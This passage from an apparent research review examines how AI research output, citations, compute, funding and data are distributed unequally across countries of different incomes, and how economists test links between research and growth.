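About a fifth of the NeurIPS 2025 credits have no known country, but they are unlikely to explain the difference. Nearly half of these credits would have to belong to lower-middle-income countries for those countries to reach even 10 per cent of the total. Some of the difference must come from applied work that researchers would never submit to these conferences.

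Bakhtiarifard and colleagues conclude that low- and middle-income countries are under-represented and that the distribution has become more skewed in recent years. Their figures support the first claim, but the second is wrong for these countries as a group, whose share at NeurIPS rose from about 4 to 30 per cent between 2015 and 2025. The second claim is closer to the truth if China is excluded. China's classification also affects the older figures. Between 2009 and 2010, the lower-middle-income group's credits at NeurIPS fell from 10.8 papers to 3.8 and the upper-middle-income group's rose from 0.4 to 9.4, mainly because the World Bank moved China from the lower group to the upper one.

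A few countries dominate the leading conferences. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, counts 12,046 authors in China, 9,058 in the United States and 1,120 in third-placed South Korea in its *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. The United Kingdom, Germany, Singapore, Canada and Australia complete the top eight. In Chuvpilo's 2020 ranking of countries by their papers at leading conferences, no country in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia reached the top ten. Singapore now ranks near the top, but it is a rich city-state and not typical of Southeast Asia.

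China has 46 per cent of the authors in Paper Copilot's top eight, far more than the upper-middle-income group's share of papers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a large team at one Chinese university adds many authors but only one institution. Paper Copilot also seems to count Hong Kong as part of China, since its list of countries omits Hong Kong even though the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 entries. The World Bank treats Hong Kong as a separate high-income economy.

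*‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (The Star, 2026) reports similar figures for ICLR 2026. Of the papers from the 50 most productive institutions, mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half, with Hong Kong alone at 7.7 per cent, and the United States had about 32 per cent. Counting only these institutions leaves out most countries with small research communities.

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) names the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2019, as one of the newer institutions that stood out at NeurIPS 2025. UNCTAD's regional list classes the United Arab Emirates as developing, but the country is also very rich. Daniel Rajaonarivelomanantsoa, a doctoral student from Madagascar, is a rarer case. He co-authored one of the 77 papers that NeurIPS chose for oral presentation in 2025, and IT News Africa's *Madagascar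 Student’s Journey to NeurIPS Success Powered by Google Support* (2025) describes him as the first Africa-based researcher to do so.

None of these figures is an acceptance rate. NeurIPS (2025) received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, or about one in four. If a country has 40 accepted papers, its researchers may have submitted 160 and had about the average acceptance rate, or submitted 800 and had 95 per cent of them rejected. The first case would suggest a shortage of researchers, money or interest in the conference, while the second would suggest a problem with the papers or the reviewing. Without submission counts by country, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

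### Citation gaps within the same venue and topic

Average citations could differ between countries simply because they publish in different places or on different subjects. Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, which covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They used about 70,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive, and counted citations between papers in the archive. A program identified each paper's country from its title page, and its results matched the team's own reading for 84.5 per cent of a sample of 1,000 papers.

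Institutions in North America and Western Europe published 65 per cent of the papers studied, while those in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia together published 3.7 per cent. A detailed comparison of citations was possible only for the ten countries with the most papers, so the main results cover China and India but not the poorer countries of the South.

Among those ten countries, the gap in average citations between the most cited and the least cited rose from 6.3 in 2000 to 15.1 in 2021. Medians were much closer in 2021, at 6 for the United States and 3 for India. Much of the gap in averages therefore comes from a few very highly cited papers, mostly American, British and Canadian.

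The gap persisted when Rungta and colleagues compared papers from the same venue. In all thirteen venues they examined, the median American paper had more citations than the median for the venue, and the median Chinese and Indian papers had fewer. The median Japanese paper also had fewer in twelve of the venues. Japan is a rich country with a long research tradition, so national income cannot be the whole explanation.

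They then grouped papers by common two-word phrases in their titles, such as "sentiment analysis". The United States was above the median in all ten groups, China in three and India in one. Three of the groups had fairly similar numbers of American and Chinese papers:

| Topic | US median citations | Chinese median citations | US papers | Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction | 10.0 | 6.0 | 100 | 81 |
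| Dependency parsing | 10.5 | 7.5 | 96 | 68 |
| Sentiment analysis | 7.0 | 4.0 | 82 | 65 |

Year of publication is harder to rule out as an explanation for the citation gap. Chinese output grew late, so the typical Chinese paper in the archive is probably newer than the typical American one and has had less time to collect citations. The comparisons by venue and by topic both pool papers from many years. Rungta and colleagues compared papers of the same age and found that the gap between the most-cited and least-cited of the ten countries was about 3.5 citations within two years of publication and about 23 after fifteen, but they did not control for venue or topic in that comparison. A gap remains after controlling for year, venue or topic separately, but its size after controlling for all three together is unknown.

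The widening from 3.5 to 23 may also be less dramatic than it looks, because the difference can grow while the ratio stays the same. More encouragingly, authors in the ten countries now spread their references more evenly among countries than they did in 2000.

### Who defines fairness

Recognition matters most in work that others adopt as a standard, such as research on AI bias. Researchers in this field study how AI systems come to treat some groups unfairly. They define fairness and create benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on the subject, most published since 2015.

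In 48.7 per cent of the papers, the first author worked in the United States. The American share was highest, at 58.3 per cent, in the largest category, which covers general definitions of fairness and methods for reducing bias. China's share of that category was 1.3 per cent. The United States produces about 12 per cent of all AI papers, so its share of research on what counts as fair is far larger than its share of the field as a whole. India had 20 first-authored papers, and the rest of the Global South outside China had very few.

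Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal, argue that researchers elsewhere then apply these definitions as if they were universal. Direct eye contact, for instance, often passes for confidence in Western countries but can seem disrespectful in Japan. A program that scored job interviews partly on eye contact could pass a fairness test designed in California and still score Japanese applicants unfairly. Some members of the team had earlier found biases in the Nepali context that tests developed elsewhere did not fully capture. The 692 papers show who writes the definitions. The team acknowledges that they do not show that American methods fail abroad, though it is reasonable to suspect that the methods cause harm there.

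The collection also favors the North because the team searched mainly English-language databases. They think wider coverage would change the size of the imbalance but not its direction. That seems right, since first authors in the United States wrote 337 of the papers, while those in China wrote 51 and those in India wrote 20.

The United States dominates citations because it publishes so many papers. The median American paper had 13 citations, fewer than the median Canadian (21), Austrian (19) or Spanish (17) paper. China and India had the lowest medians among the eleven countries with enough papers to compare. China's low median may be partly due to subject. Chinese researchers concentrated on language models and recommender systems, where the median paper had 6 and 3 citations respectively, and wrote little on general fairness, where the median was 13. The three most-cited papers received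 more than a fifth of all citations in the collection.

### What could explain the gap

Quality is the most obvious explanation for the citation gap, since better work should generally attract more citations. Researchers with more computing power, more time and more experienced colleagues can run larger experiments and write clearer papers. Comparing papers from the same conference removes only some of this difference in quality, because accepted papers range from barely adequate to outstanding.

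Subject matter can lower citations even when the work is excellent. Rungta and colleagues point out that many countries with few NLP papers have many languages. Indonesia has 710 and Nigeria 524. A paper on one of these languages may be very useful to its speakers but get few citations, because few researchers work on that language. Grouping papers by two words in a title misses such differences, since a paper on sentiment analysis in English would fall into the same group as one on sentiment analysis in Hausa.

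Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries doing similar research*, controlled for subject matter using nearly 20 million papers in about 150 fields. They compared the citations between each pair of countries with how similar the text of their abstracts was. The leading research countries received more citations than this similarity would predict and peripheral countries received fewer, and the imbalance grew over time. These results make it hard to attribute the whole citation gap to subject matter. Differences in quality could still contribute, because papers with similar abstracts can differ in how well the research was done. The study also covers science in general, so the size of the imbalance may differ in machine learning.

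Visibility probably matters too, because people can only cite work they know about. ICLR (2025) reports 11,039 participants from 85 countries. More than two-thirds came from ten countries and territories, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Researchers who attend can explain their papers in person and meet people who may later cite them. Attendance is also partly a result of success, since researchers with accepted papers have the strongest reason to go.

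Citation habits can create a gap even between papers of equal quality. Rungta and colleagues found that authors in each of the ten countries cite their compatriots more than anyone else and also cite American work heavily. Suppose a large country publishes 900 papers and a small one 100, all equally good and each with ten references. If authors in both countries reserve half their references for compatriots and spread the rest in proportion to each country's output, papers from both countries average ten citations. If only the large country's authors favour their compatriots, and the small country's authors spread all their references in proportion to output, the large country's papers average 10.5 citations and the small country's 5.5.

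Missing data can have a similar effect. OpenAlex more often lacks the reference lists of articles from poorer countries, so it misses any citations those articles gave to neighbouring researchers.

Networks also influence who reviews papers. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) examined conferences held between 2020 and 2024 in computer systems, a neighbouring field. At four of them, the share of reviewing committee members from Asian institutions was 10 to 13 percentage points below Asia's share of accepted papers. Under-representation on committees evidently does not by itself keep a region out, though it may still affect which topics reviewers consider important.

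Reviewer prejudice is the hardest explanation to assess from citations. If reviewers held Indian papers to a higher standard than American ones, the accepted Indian papers should be better on average, other things being equal, and should collect more citations. Rungta and colleagues found that the Indian papers collected fewer. This is weak evidence against prejudice as the main cause, because the argument applies best to papers that were barely accepted and the comparison uses typical ones. The argument also fails if the people who choose what to cite share the reviewers' prejudice, because good Indian papers would then be under-cited.

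A low citation count can have several causes, and the count alone cannot separate them. A paper from Kampala with two citations may be weak, may concern a language that few people study, may have gone unnoticed, or may have been distrusted because of where it came from. These causes also reinforce one another through the Matthew effect. To isolate prejudice, researchers need experiments that keep the paper the same and change only the author's apparent country.

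## Surveys and inventories of research capacity

Part of the citation gap probably arises long before papers reach reviewers, because researchers have unequal resources. Computing power, or *compute*, is one component of a country's research capacity, along with people, data, money and institutions. It is the easiest to map because cloud companies publish where they offer it.

### Where the chips are

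Machine learning models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which perform many calculations at once. Most researchers who need many of these chips rent them from cloud companies. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) inventories what nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies rent out. Together, the nine hold about 70 per cent of the global market.

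ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, spread over 33 countries. In 24 of those countries, customers could rent chips powerful enough to train models, while the other nine had only chips suited to running trained models. The European Union had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

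A country can host data centres without controlling them, so Hawkins and colleagues also recorded who owns each one and who makes its chips. According to The Decoder, American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States. Only the United States, China and a few European countries host AI data centres run by their own companies.

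For a researcher, access to chips matters more than their location or ownership. A student in Nairobi can train a model on chips in Frankfurt, and the slight connection delay does not affect the result. Researchers in a country missing from the inventory may therefore still have access to computing power. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) list other obstacles they face, namely volatile exchange rates, payment systems that cloud companies do not accept, and strict data laws. For example, if the law forbids a hospital to send patient records abroad, its researchers cannot analyse them on foreign chips.

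The inventory omits small local cloud companies, university clusters and the chips that technology firms keep for themselves. It also counts a region with 50 chips the same as one with 50,000. The OECD, which now runs an automated version of the method, warns that cloud companies do not disclose how many GPUs they have. If the largest regions are in the United States and China, as seems likely, the count understates how concentrated compute is. An earlier census by the same team found GPUs for hire in 30 countries, according to TIME, but it covered only six companies, so the rise to 33 countries may come from adding three more companies.

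The World Bank has figures by income group, though they cover computing in general and not only AI:

| Share of total (%) | High | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of co-location data centres, June 2025 | 77 | 18 | 5 | less than 0.1 |
| Purchases of US cloud computing exports, 2023 | 84 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

The first row covers only co-location centres, which rent out space for other companies' servers, so it leaves out the centres that technology giants build for themselves. The second row leaves out American customers and Chinese cloud companies. Even so, the lower-middle-income group's 2 to 5 per cent is closer to its 1 per cent share of papers at NeurIPS 2025 than to its share of all AI papers, of which India alone publishes nearly a tenth. Perhaps the leading conferences favour work that needs large experiments, which much applied research can do without.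 Compute and conference papers may also both rise with wealth and have little direct effect on each other.

Supercomputers are distributed even more unequally. In June 2025, high-income countries had 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest listed machines. The list is unreliable for China, because Chinese centres have largely stopped entering their newest machines. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship in developing countries, puts China's stock at the equivalent of 400,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1 per cent of the listed capacity, far less than their 15 per cent share of the world's GDP would suggest.

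Universities in rich countries also have little compute compared with the largest firms. Stanford HAI credits 87 of the notable AI models released in 2025 to industry and one to academia. A researcher in Kampala has far less compute than one at Stanford, but neither can train a model on the scale of OpenAI's or Google's.

### The 5 per cent claim

Many writers on African AI repeat that only 5 per cent of the continent's practitioners have the compute they need. The figure comes from Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power it needs*, a guest article for the UN's development agency. They analysed the compute usage of 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that runs data science competitions, and sorted them by how they got access:

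| Share of members | Access to compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | GPUs in their own offices |
| 4% | GPUs rented in the cloud, usually for about $1,000 a month |
| 95% | Laptops without GPUs, or Google Colab, a cloud service with a limited free allowance |

Tsado and Lee describe usage data and give no survey question, although the trade magazine ITWeb Brainstorm later called this a survey. They measured how members got compute, not how much they needed. Some of the 95 per cent may be students for whom Colab is enough. Tsado and Lee say that most of the 4 per cent can afford only about two hours a day on an old chip. Zindi's members are also not a random sample of African researchers.

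There is also no comparison with richer countries. Most members of an American competition site might well use laptops and free services too. Lee co-founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and their article argues for a $15 million investment in shared GPU clusters. The breakdown of members is good evidence that few people in one large network have regular use of GPUs, but it does not establish what share of African researchers lack the compute their work requires.

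### A survey of African institutions

For *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*, Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) surveyed institutions instead of individuals. They received 118 responses from 28 countries in March and April 2026 and kept the 67 that were complete and consistent enough to use. Respondents rated each item at one of four maturity levels, scored from 0 to 3. The team averaged the scores in each area, then combined these averages, giving the most weight to ordinary processors and GPUs.

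The average score was 1.20 out of 3, which the team reports as 40.1 per cent readiness. This percentage depends on the team's choice of weights and does not measure what share of their compute needs African institutions can meet. No institutions in rich countries answered the same questions for comparison. The institutions also rated themselves. Since the team recruited through mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, institutions with an interest in computing were probably more likely to respond, and the true average may be lower.

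Scores were lowest for GPUs, ordinary processors, software and connectivity, and many institutions were weak in several areas. Some had trouble importing equipment, and others lacked staff who could run a GPU cluster. The poor connectivity surprised the team because Africa has about 38 national research networks. They suspect the problem is inside campuses, where old wiring or firewall rules can slow traffic from a fast national connection.

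Korir and colleagues reasonably conclude that the problem is "not hardware scarcity alone", but hardware scored among the worst areas and remains a large part of the problem. A survey like this can show which inputs are poor, but not which one holds research back most. More GPUs would do little for a university with frequent power cuts and nobody to maintain the equipment. Even Tsado, co-author of the 5 per cent claim, warns with Miller in a piece for the World Economic Forum that new African data centres could sit empty without suitable data, reliable power and enough demand.

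### What one experiment costs

Suppose a doctoral student needs eight chips for 72 hours, or 576 chip-hours, to adapt an existing model to a new language.

Tsado and Lee give two prices for Nvidia's A100, an older chip that many researchers still use. One passage gives $1,000 a month for two hours a day, or about $17 an hour, and another gives $5,000 a month for five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. The second price is close to what Amazon charged in 2024 for a machine with eight A100s, so it probably covers all eight. If so, one chip costs about $4.17 an hour and the student's run costs $2,400.

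The table compares the cost of the run with annual income per person at two World Bank thresholds. The $2 price is an assumption, included because some specialised providers charge less than the largest companies.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Share of a year's income, high-income threshold ($14,375) | Share of a year's income, low-income ceiling ($1,175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1,152 | 8% | 98% |
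| $4.17 | $2,400 | 17% | 204% |
| $16.67 | $9,600 | 67% | 817% |

If each student's stipend equalled the average income, a run at the middle price would cost two months' stipend in the richer country and about two years' in the poorer one. It would take an even smaller share of a stipend in the United States or Germany, where incomes are far above the threshold. Grants and university budgets usually pay for such runs, rather than students, but these are also smaller in poor countries. A paper usually needs more than one run, and ten at the middle price would cost $24,000.

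GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile phone industry's trade association, finds that computing costs are similar across regions but much higher relative to incomes in Africa. It puts the price of a GPU at 75 per cent of GDP per person in Kenya and 69 per cent in Senegal. These must be fairly cheap GPUs, since Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000, which is more than eight years' income per person even at the top of the lower-middle-income group that includes both countries.

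### Research money

High-income countries as a group spend more than 2 per cent of their GDP on research and development, while most low-income countries spend well under half a per cent. Because the poorer countries spend a smaller share of a smaller income, the gap in research money is wider than the gap in income. For example, a country with an income of $50,000 per person that puts 2.5 per cent of it into research spends $1,250 per person, while one with an income of $1,000 per person that puts in 0.25 per cent spends $2.50. Income per person differs by a factor of 50, and research spending per person by a factor of 500.

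Official statistics on research spending rarely separate machine learning from other subjects. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Diversity in Healthcare LLM Research*, looked instead at who funded published papers. They collected 1,274 articles on language models in medicine, published between January 2021 and July 2024, and found 519 recorded funding sources.

| Location of funder | Funding sources | Share (%) |
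|---|---|---|
| North America | 307 | 59.2 |
| Europe | 106 | 20.4 |
| Asia, low- and middle-income | 58 | 11.2 |
| Asia, high-income | 41 | 7.9 |
| Oceania | 3 | 0.6 |
| South America | 3 | 0.6 |
| Africa | 1 | 0.2 |

Only three of the 519 funders were in low- and middle-income countries outside Asia, one in Africa and two in South America. These figures count funders, not dollars, so a small travel grant has the same weight as a five-year programme. The team tested the figures by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. Africa's share averaged 2.0 per cent in those samples, ten times its share in the original data, so the test is unreliable for regions with so few funders.

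Low- and middle-income countries together supplied 11.8 per cent of the funding sources and 12.9 per cent of the author entries. These shares are close, so they provide no evidence that funders in rich countries paid for much of the research in poorer ones. However, researchers without grants may never have written a paper, and a study of published papers cannot count them.

Private money is distributed even more unevenly than public money. The World Bank cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $104 billion on AI data centres in 2024, about 80 times the total budget of India's national AI mission (roughly $1.25 billion). Most of the companies' spending supports commercial products, but it also lets their researchers run far larger experiments.

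### Researchers and emigration

High-income countries as a group have several thousand researchers per million inhabitants across all subjects, while low-income countries usually have fewer than 200. A country of 10 million people with 100 researchers per million has 1,000 researchers. Only a handful of them may work on machine learning, and the departure of one or two could end a university's research in the subject.

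The best current figures on emigration concern moves to the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the latest year alone. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 11 moved in the latest year and 55 in the year before, so almost half of the total fall happened in a single year.

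The headline figure counts people from Nigeria or India together with people leaving Britain or Canada, so it does not show that poorer countries are keeping more of their researchers. Some who would once have gone to California may also now go to London, Toronto or Abu Dhabi. Fewer moves abroad could even harm research at home, if students lose the chance to train at well-equipped universities and bring their skills back.

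Universities also lose researchers to employers in the same country. Korir and colleagues note that African institutions struggle to keep specialists in data science and advanced computing because companies pay better. A researcher who leaves a university in Accra for a bank in the same city will probably stop publishing. This reduces Ghana's paper count as much as emigration would, but the country keeps the researcher's skills.

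### Where the data come from

Researchers can copy most datasets free of charge, which should make data the easiest input to share, but shared datasets suit the places that made them. Researchers at Princeton began ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, gathers the web pages on which many language models are trained, and English is the most common language in those pages.

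Tests of AI systems are similarly skewed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, report that test sets are overwhelmingly in English and a few other well-resourced languages, and are scarce or missing for most African languages. The paper also cites a review of research on online platforms in which 84 per cent of the studies used Western samples. Three studies of commercial face and speech recognition in India found that services that did well on Western test data did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

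A researcher working on Luganda or Quechua may therefore have to spend months collecting and labeling data before starting an experiment that a colleague working on English could run the same afternoon. Unlike the student's 576 chip-hours, which are used up in one run, a good collection of recorded speech can serve hundreds of later projects.

### Whether poorer countries need frontier models

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a UN body, likewise argues in a November 2026 brief that investment is scarcest in data and the rules for managing them, although these have the highest reuse value. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief's main claim is that countries do not have to build frontier models, the largest and most capable systems, but can also use existing systems or adapt models that anyone can download.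 Openly available models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data are enough to produce useful language models at modest cost.

The panel also warns against judging a country by its numbers of chips, models and trained people alone. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a country also needs expertise, relevant data and effective institutions. Access to foreign systems is not enough either, because many perform much worse in under-represented languages, and users can bypass their safety protections more easily in some of those languages.

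The inventories mostly support the panel. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center says that 2,000 GPUs could support only a handful of meaningful AI projects in Africa, and that India's AI mission has 38,000 for a similar population. This is right if a meaningful project means training a very large model, but 2,000 GPUs could also run 250 eight-GPU experiments at once. Running continuously, they could complete about 30,000 of the student's 72-hour runs in a year. For most academic research, a modest shared cluster would be a very large improvement.

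Publication counts also support the panel's argument. Low- and middle-income countries other than China and India produced about 14 per cent of the world's AI papers between 2000 and 2024 with almost no supercomputers. The argument is weaker for research at the leading conferences, where these countries publish far less. It is also about benefiting from AI, which a country can do in its clinics and on its farms while publishing little about it.

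Tech Policy Press raises a different objection, that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. It then gains capacity without gaining control. Similarly, a research team that adapts a downloaded model can do original work on its own language, but it cannot study how the developer chose the original training data unless the developer reveals it.

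### Whether the root problem is funding

An AI audit is an independent check of how a particular system works and whom it harms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in public services. They argue that the shortage of audits is at root "not a capacity problem but a funding problem". If funders made independent evaluation a condition of funding, they say, people would acquire the skills to supply it.

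Most of the evidence comes from Eticas, the Spanish auditing organisation that published the paper. Between 2022 and 2026, it assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda. Small teams did the work on modest budgets and found correctable problems in every system. Each of its projects in these regions took place because a development agency, bank or UN programme chose to pay for it.

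This shows that money can already buy audits in poor countries, but not that it would create local auditors, because Eticas brought experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. Eticas would also benefit if funders required more audits. A later section also weakens the paper's claim by calling state capacity "the binding constraint". An audit changes little if no public body can act on the findings, just as a landslide warning is useless if no official can pass it on to the village.

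Some of the missing audits were completed but kept secret. In 2020, Eticas completed an audit of a Latin American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children by risk, and found that the system had missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. A lack of skills or money was not the main obstacle in either case.

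Brazil is a better case for the funding argument. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that (at most about $21 million) is for oversight and governance. A country with that budget and many universities could train auditors if its government wanted to. In the poorest countries, lack of money and lack of skills are harder to separate. Korir and colleagues found that some institutions had obtained computing equipment but had few people able to run it. They also found that many institutions can win an occasional grant, but few can cover the running costs every year. One-off grants for chips or audits would not solve these problems, whereas steady funding could also pay the people who learn to do the work.

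## Cross-country statistics on research and economic development

If researchers in poorer countries mainly lack money, countries should publish more as they grow richer. Economists look for such patterns by comparing many countries. Paper counts can show that richer countries publish more, but they cannot by themselves show that wealth causes research or that research causes growth, because something else, such as good schools, may raise both income and research.

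### How steeply papers rise with income

The usual tool is a regression, which fits a line through the data for all countries. A simple version is

*ln(papers) = a + b × ln(GDP) + c × ln(population) + error*

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and *ln* is the natural logarithm, which lets one line fit countries as different in size as Laos and the United States. The coefficient *b* is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the number of papers rises when GDP is 1 per cent higher and population is the same. If *b* is 1.5, a country with twice another's GDP and the same population should publish about 2.8 times as many papers (2 to the power of 1.5). The error is the distance between a country's actual output and the line.

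*Worldwide Use and Impact of the NASA Astrophysics Data System Digital Library* (2009) measured each country's astronomy research by how much its astronomers used an online library of papers. The number of astronomers was proportional to GDP, and research was proportional to the number of astronomers multiplied by GDP per person. Research was therefore proportional to GDP² divided by population, so a country with twice the GDP of another with the same population would do four times as much astronomy (an elasticity of 2). The rule worked reasonably well for countries whose research differed by a factor of ten thousand, although the constant of proportionality for Asian countries differed from the European one by a factor of three.

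The closest published estimates for AI come from *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026), which uses somewhat different equations. The study identified the AI models used in 74,029 natural language processing papers published since 2018. For each year, it regressed the logarithm of GDP per person on countries' paper counts and the share of their papers using each type of model. A 10-percentage-point higher share of papers using large downloadable models was associated with 20 to 33 per cent higher GDP per person. The same difference in the share using older, smaller models from around 2018 was associated with no difference in GDP per person in 2023 and 2024, but with 26 per cent lower GDP per person in 2025. Paid models that run on the developer's own computers had the weakest association with GDP per person.

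Use of free models tracks national wealth more closely than use of paid ones. Researchers need chips to run a model they download, but not to use one that a company charges for by the query. Use of the largest downloadable models was also still the most concentrated across institutions in 2026.

Taking the reciprocal of these coefficients does not give the elasticity of research with respect to income. In a regression with two variables, the slope of *y* on *x* multiplied by the slope of *x* on *y* equals the square of their correlation. If papers rise by 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income and the correlation is 0.8, the reverse regression gives a slope of 0.43, whereas the reciprocal of 1.5 is 0.67. Using GDP as the dependent variable also does not show that research affects it, and Dong and colleagues call their results correlational.

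Anthropic estimated that 1 per cent higher GDP per person goes with 0.7 per cent more use of its Claude models per person, an often-quoted figure that measures the use of AI rather than research on it. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* reanalysed the company's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries. Scientific impact follows a similar pattern, according to *The link between countries' economic and scientific wealth has a complex dependence* (2021). The share of a country's papers that are among the world's most cited 10 per cent correlates strongly with GDP per person across all countries, but hardly at all among countries with similar incomes.

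Neither result proves that income stops mattering within a group, because differences in income can explain little of the variation among countries with similar incomes. Suppose the same line relates income to research everywhere and accounts for 80 per cent of the variation among all countries. In a group whose log incomes are only a quarter as spread out, it would account for 20 per cent. Income would still be a poor guide to which of two middle-income countries does better research.

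A country's income probably affects its research output mainly through research budgets. *Publish or Patent* (2011) found that research spending alone predicted countries' shares of the world's papers well, and that adding the number of researchers barely improved the prediction. Part of the close fit may come from fitting a line through two clusters of countries.

### Countries far from the line

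Comparing each place's share of AI papers with its share of world GDP roughly identifies the exceptions. The paper shares below are Stanford HAI's for 2024 and exclude papers with no known country. The GDP shares are rounded and use market exchange rates.

| | Share of AI papers (%) | Share of world GDP (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 12.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| China | 29.2 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
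| United States | 12.0 | 26 | 0.5 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.3 |

India is far above the line and Latin America is far below it. Sub-Saharan Africa publishes very little per person, but more relative to GDP than the United States does. Poverty therefore accounts for much of sub-Saharan Africa's small share but much less of Latin America's. Adjusting GDP for local prices, which are low in India, reduces India's ratio to about 1.5 and raises the US ratio to about 0.8.

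AI research does not follow the astronomy rule. By that rule, the United States should do nearly ten times as much research as China, but it publishes less than half as many AI papers. Perhaps machine learning needs less expensive equipment than astronomy, at least for ordinary papers. China's government has also made AI a national priority, which a line based on GDP and population does not account for.

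Small countries can be even further from the line. In Andersson Lipcsey's comparison, Tunisia had at least 39 times as many internationally co-authored AI papers per person as Ivory Coast, but its income per person is less than twice as high. Even with an elasticity of 2, that income gap would account for less than a fourfold difference in papers per person.

Some of the distance from the line is measurement error. The count behind Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026), like Stanford HAI's, leaves out papers published only in languages other than English, and it also omits many Chinese journals. These omissions probably make Latin America's shortfall look larger and China's surplus look smaller than they are.

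### Testing which comes first

If wealth causes research, income should rise before papers do. If research causes growth, papers should rise first. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test of this kind in 1969. It asks whether past papers help to predict growth once past growth is known. A version that looks back two years uses the equation

*growth(t) = a + b₁ growth(t−1) + b₂ growth(t−2) + c₁ papers(t−1) + c₂ papers(t−2) + error*

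Here *t* is the year, and "papers" usually means the growth in the number of papers. The test has four steps:

1. Predict each year's economic growth from growth in the two previous years alone, then square the errors and add them up.
2. Add the figures for papers to the equation and repeat the calculation.
3. Check whether the errors shrank by more than chance would explain.
4. Swap the roles: predict papers from past papers, and see whether adding past growth helps.

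Suppose that there are 40 years of data and the squared errors add up to 100 without papers and 80 with them. The equation with papers has five coefficients, two of them for papers. The test statistic is the improvement per added coefficient divided by the remaining error per spare observation:

*F = [(100 − 80) / 2] / [80 / (40 − 5)] ≈ 4.4*

If papers had no predictive value, F would exceed 3.3 only about 5 per cent of the time. When F is above that level, an economist would say that papers "Granger-cause" growth. The reverse test may succeed too, in which case each series helps to predict the other.

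For science as a whole, the results are mixed. *Does research output cause economic growth or vice versa?* applied a version of the test to 34 OECD countries for 1981 to 2011. The number of papers published helped predict later economic growth in the United States, but the reverse was true in several other rich countries. Results also vary among Asian economies. Papers predicted growth in South Korea and Taiwan, growth predicted papers in Japan, and prediction ran both ways in Hong Kong.

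Much older data favour the view that wealth leads to research. For early modern Europe, *Quantifying the scientific revolution* found that the best predictors of a country's scientific production were its production in the previous period and its GDP per person. Proximity to other scientific countries did not improve the prediction once the model included income. Poland and Hungary, for example, were close to Germany but did not develop vibrant scientific communities until the nineteenth century, when their economies began to grow rapidly.

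A Granger test can suggest that research causes growth when the research was actually funded in anticipation of that growth. If a government discovers gas in 2010, borrows against it to hire 500 lecturers in 2011, and begins exporting the gas in 2015, the number of papers will rise before GDP does. The test will then suggest that the papers caused growth that came from the gas. It can also miss a real effect that takes twenty years, such as training engineers who later found companies, because it usually includes lags of only a few years.

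### Physics, computer science and later growth

The choice of subject matters too. In *Productivity in Physical and Chemical Science Predicts the Future Economic Growth*, Jaffe, Caicedo and colleagues (2013) asked which sciences countries emphasised before they grew quickly. They measured emphasis as a subject's share of a country's papers divided by its share of the world's papers. They then correlated countries' rankings on this ratio with their rankings on growth in GDP per person over the next five years.

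| Correlation with growth over the next five years | 1996 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Materials science | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Chemistry | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
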